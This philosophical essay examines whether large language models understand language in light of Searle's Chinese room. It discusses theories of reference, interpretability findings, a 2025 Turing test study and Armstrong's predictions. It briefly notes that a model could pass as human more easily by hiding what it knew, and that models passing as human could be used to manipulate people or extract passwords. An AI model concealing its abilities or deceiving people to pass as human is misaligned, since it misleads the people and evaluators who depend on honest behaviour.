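Something must settle what an ambiguous word means, but it is less clear that only an intention could do this. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, and its vector for "bat" has kept the animal features and lost the sporting ones. The model will probably go on to write about wings, not a cricket match. The vector then does much of what Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that this is an intention, because they think a model has no beliefs or aims. They may be right, but the argument then depends mostly on their second premise. To defend it, they need to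 say what an intention requires that the model's internal state lacks.

Searle's view is more moderate. He accepted that the symbols leaving the room mean something to the Chinese speakers who read them, although he thought this meaning was only borrowed. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a chatbot's recipe for hamburgers strictly speaking means nothing, even if someone uses it to cook dinner. They accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from such text, and they try to explain why it seems meaningful. This makes their conclusion easier to accept, but it also makes it matter less whether we call the text meaningful.

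### Three possible sources of meaning

A model's words might get their meaning from their connections with one another. Schüle relates the vectors to an old idea in linguistics, that words which appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Wright told Mounk that nobody tells a model what words mean, yet a representation of their meanings appears in its mathematics as it learns to predict more of the "gibberish symbols" it receives. Connections between words would explain how a model represents a hamburger as more like a sandwich than a tax refund. They don't show that the word "hamburger" is about actual hamburgers, because the same pattern of connections might fit something else.

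A model's words might also inherit their reference from people. Someone who has never met Aristotle can still talk about him by using the name as other people do. Cappelen and Dever, and Mandelkern and Linzen, have argued that a model might refer to things in this way. Its word "hamburger" would be about hamburgers because the word comes from people who have eaten them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this works only in unusual cases. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat, her words mean whatever the first speaker meant. But a model often produces a sentence that nobody has written before, so there is no first speaker to settle what "bat" means. This objection is good when a word is ambiguous, but weaker for "hamburger", which nearly everyone in the training text used for the same sort of thing. It is harder to say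 whether a model can use a word *as other people do* without intending to.

Even if a language model's words can inherit their reference from human speakers, inherited reference isn't understanding. A parrot that has learned to say "Aristotle" from a philosopher may be repeating the name of a real man, but it doesn't know anything about him.

The last possibility is that people's ratings connect the model's words with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this, using theories on which a state's history helps determine what it is about. Raters prefer true answers, so training may select internal states because they help the model get facts right. Schüle disagrees. He thinks such training controls a model's output without much changing its internal representations, and he points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities with meaning before anyone trained them this way. On a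 historical theory, though, it also matters why a state is there, and a state that training barely changed might still have survived because it led to true answers.

If reference comes from other speakers or from raters, the program isn't enough to give a model's words meaning. Suppose a faulty printer by chance printed a rulebook containing the same weights as a trained model. An operator who followed it would be running the same program. But no speakers or raters would have influenced those weights, so on these theories the operator's answers would lack the meaning that the trained model's answers have. Strong AI in its strict form would then be false even if the words of today's language models have meaning. Only the first theory, on which meaning comes from connections inside the model, would support strict strong AI.

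Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks words have meaning within a practice where people make commitments, challenge one another and face the consequences, so it is a mistake to look for meaning inside a language model. When a person talks to a model, only the person judges whether an answer is correct, and only people are responsible for what happens next. Fenoglio thinks this would be true however capable the model became, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in the practice.

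This is a plausible account of responsibility. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, nobody can punish it by taking away a licence. But a speaker can understand a word without being responsible for what they say. A toddler who shouts "Hot!" and pulls her hand away from the stove understands the word, although we would hardly hold her to a commitment.

### What researchers find inside a model

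Keller and Eisenmann distinguish what training rewards from the abilities it produces. They think people confuse the two when they say, as they often do, that a language model can't understand anything because it only predicts the next token. A system that reliably predicts what follows "4,318 × 7 =" has to multiply or get the same result some other way. Researchers have to look inside a model to learn how it makes its predictions.

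Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, asked whether models handle grammar separately in each language. They studied two models, Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity in each model's middle layer into many features. Then, for each language and each grammatical concept, such as plural or past tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's activity, and identified the 32 features with the most influence on the classifier's output.

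For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender. To test whether the classifiers depended on shared features, the team removed every feature that at least two languages shared. Accuracy for Llama fell to 61 per cent, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 per cent, so the classifiers relied mostly on a small set of features. The team could also change the grammar of the model's translations by turning features up or down.

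These results are relevant to understanding in the sense of being able to use a language. A phrase book would have separate entries for the plural in French and in Turkish, but these models have learned something the two have in common. The results don't show that a model's words are about anything. Searle might say they support him, since the experiment is about grammar, and what the models share across languages may still be syntax. But the results do complicate Cole's example of a program whose Chinese and Korean answers come from two different minds, because if one set of features serves many languages, the answers in different languages may have more in common than he imagined.

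Fenoglio describes an experiment on whether a system knows what it is thinking. The researcher Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and measured how this affected what the model reported about its own state. Lindsey found that the model had a limited ability to report such changes, but this ability was highly unreliable and depended on the context. The operator couldn't tell from the numbers on his desk which concept someone had inserted, so here too the model may be able to do something that he can't. But a correct report doesn't show that there is any experience behind it, since a car's dashboard can also correctly report that the oil is low.

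Other tests have found gaps in how models connect ideas. Keller and Eisenmann describe a story in which a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Most people say she thinks it contains chocolate. In 2023 Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed the new one, which suggested that it had only learned a familiar pattern. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many mistakes of this kind came from failing to infer that a person can see into a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the mistakes disappeared.

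On this evidence, the models could keep track of what someone believed but had an incomplete grasp of "transparent". This looks like partial understanding, at least if understanding depends on how well someone's ideas fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder similarly said in 2023 that chatbots understand some things the way people understand quantum mechanics. We can use the equations to make predictions but have no deep understanding of why they are as they are.

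### The Turing test of 2025

Searle's imaginary program could pass for a native speaker, and real programs can now pass for humans in short conversations. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person.

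The researchers told some of the models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave the other models only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| System | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
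|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | Its 1960s rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

With random guessing, interrogators would have taken the machine for the human half the time. They took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human significantly more often than that, and so chose it more often than the actual human. In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Even GPT-4.5 with basic instructions met that standard, since interrogators were right 64 per cent of the time.

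The result shows that a machine can pass a standard version of the test, but the test is a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it can discuss far more. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games, and they most often cited the witnesses' writing style as the reason for their choice. Some picked a witness as the human because it had made a mistake or didn't know something, so a model could do better by hiding what it knew. Passing as human in a five-minute chat is also much easier than what Searle granted his opponents, which was giving answers that nobody could ever tell from a native speaker's.

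### Why better performance can't refute Searle

No result of this kind could refute Searle, because he never predicted that machines would fail. He imagined a program that already did as well as any future machine could, and argued that it would still not understand. The same reply applies to the philosopher Paul Thagard's claim that self-driving cars refute the argument. Searle could accept that a car drives perfectly and still deny that it understands anything, just as he does with the room that produces perfect Chinese.

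Choi complains that without a definition of understanding, Searle can always say that whatever a machine does isn't *real* understanding. The complaint is partly unfair, since Searle had already explained in 1980 why he thought performance wasn't enough. But he gave no other test that a machine could pass, so Choi is right that the argument can't be used to find out which machines understand.

Asking a large language model whether it understands doesn't help answer the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words. Asked later about Searle, it agreed that his argument applied to it and said that it didn't truly understand meaning as people do, which the encyclopedia notes is inconsistent with its earlier answer. People have written a great deal on both sides of the debate, so a model can learn to give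 either answer whether or not it understands anything.

Performance can still matter indirectly. Searle said that nobody had given any reason to think that programs contribute to human understanding. If language models helped scientists explain how people use and learn language, that would be a reason, and Block's point that a good theory can overrule an intuition would become more relevant. Fluent answers alone don't provide such an explanation.

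We can't use Searle's argument to predict what AI will be unable to do, for the same reason that we can't use performance to refute it. If a perfect imitation of a chemist needs no understanding, then a machine without understanding could do anything a chemist does at a desk. AI can also be dangerous without understanding what it is doing, though people sometimes say otherwise. If a program persuades an employee to reveal a password, whoever runs the program has the password, even if the program doesn't understand what a password is. Jones and Bergen warn that people could use models that pass for human to manipulate others or spread misinformation, and Searle's argument gives no reason to expect such attempts to fail.

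A lack of understanding could be dangerous if a system pursued a goal without grasping why people wanted it. But the Chinese room doesn't show that this will happen, because Searle's program never makes that kind of mistake.

### Armstrong's three predictions

Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues nevertheless tried to get predictions out of Searle's article, in a paper for a conference held in 2012. In *AI prediction case study 3*, Armstrong looked at the intuitions behind the thought experiment and came up with three predictions:

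1. Progress in explaining how syntax is related to semantics may help people design better AI.
2. Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding are mistaken, and their approach will not succeed.
3. Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does on an ordinary computer.

The prediction about symbol-handling programs has held up best. Wright told Mounk that the researchers who put formal rules for symbols at the centre of AI have lost out. But as Armstrong noted, their approach had been in decline since the 1980s, so this was hardly a forecast. When a commenter warned him about hindsight, Armstrong replied that he hadn't called these *good* predictions. The commenter also said the approach had failed because there was too much common knowledge to write down and too many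 inferences to search through. Searle hadn't mentioned either problem. His argument also applies to neural networks, so it gave no reason to expect them to do better.

The claim that philosophical progress "may help" is hard to test, but engineers have managed without such progress so far. The scientists who planned the first AI conference in 1956 assumed that they would have to describe human thought precisely before they could build it into a machine. Wright pointed out that this proved unnecessary. Language models improved greatly while philosophers still disagreed about syntax and semantics.

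The prediction about brain-like components has done worst so far. Armstrong imagined two teams racing to pass the Turing test. He reasoned that if Searle was right, only the team using brain-like parts might produce real understanding, and that it should be harder to fake understanding than to have it. The models that passed in 2025 ran on ordinary computer chips, although their programs were loosely based on networks of neurons. This was not a fair test of the prediction, because no team with similar resources built a rival out of brain-like parts. Still, if Searle is right about the models that passed, faking understanding was less of an obstacle than Armstrong assumed.

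### Machines that are more than programs

Some of Searle's critics at Berkeley made what he called the many mansions reply. They said his argument assumed that AI would always mean the computers of the time. If understanding needs special causal processes, they argued, engineers will eventually build devices that have them, and those devices will be artificial intelligence.

Searle said he had no objection to this reply, except that it trivialised strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces understanding. He had attacked the precise claim that mental processes are computations on formal symbols, and redefining strong AI this way abandons that claim. This is a fair answer to anyone defending the claim. But the reply is more important than Searle suggests for someone who wants to know whether machines will ever understand, because he and his critics agree that machines could.

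They might not need exotic new devices. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model together with a "harness", ordinary code that calls tools, keeps track of the task and feeds the results back to the model. Such a system acts, observes what happens and adjusts what it does next. An operator could run both the model and the harness by hand but, as with the robot reply, the laboratory equipment or delivery robot at the other end would still be outside him. Whether that equipment could supply what the program lacks depends on which theory of meaning is right.

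Searle's argument also leaves open many questions about consciousness and moral status. If his general argument is sound, a language model can't be in pain solely because of its program, but it could be in pain because of something else, such as the physical workings of its hardware. Two computers could then run the same program and give the same answers even though only one could suffer. Moving a model to a new kind of chip might therefore matter morally, and talking to the model wouldn't reveal whether the move had changed its capacity to suffer.

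Whether a language model understands language doesn't settle whether it could be wrong to mistreat it. A mouse understands no Chinese, but it can suffer, and most people think that this matters. If a language model had experiences, mistreating it could be wrong even if it understood none of the words it produced. Conversely, someone who thinks that understanding doesn't require consciousness could accept that a model understands Chinese perfectly and still doubt that anything could hurt it.
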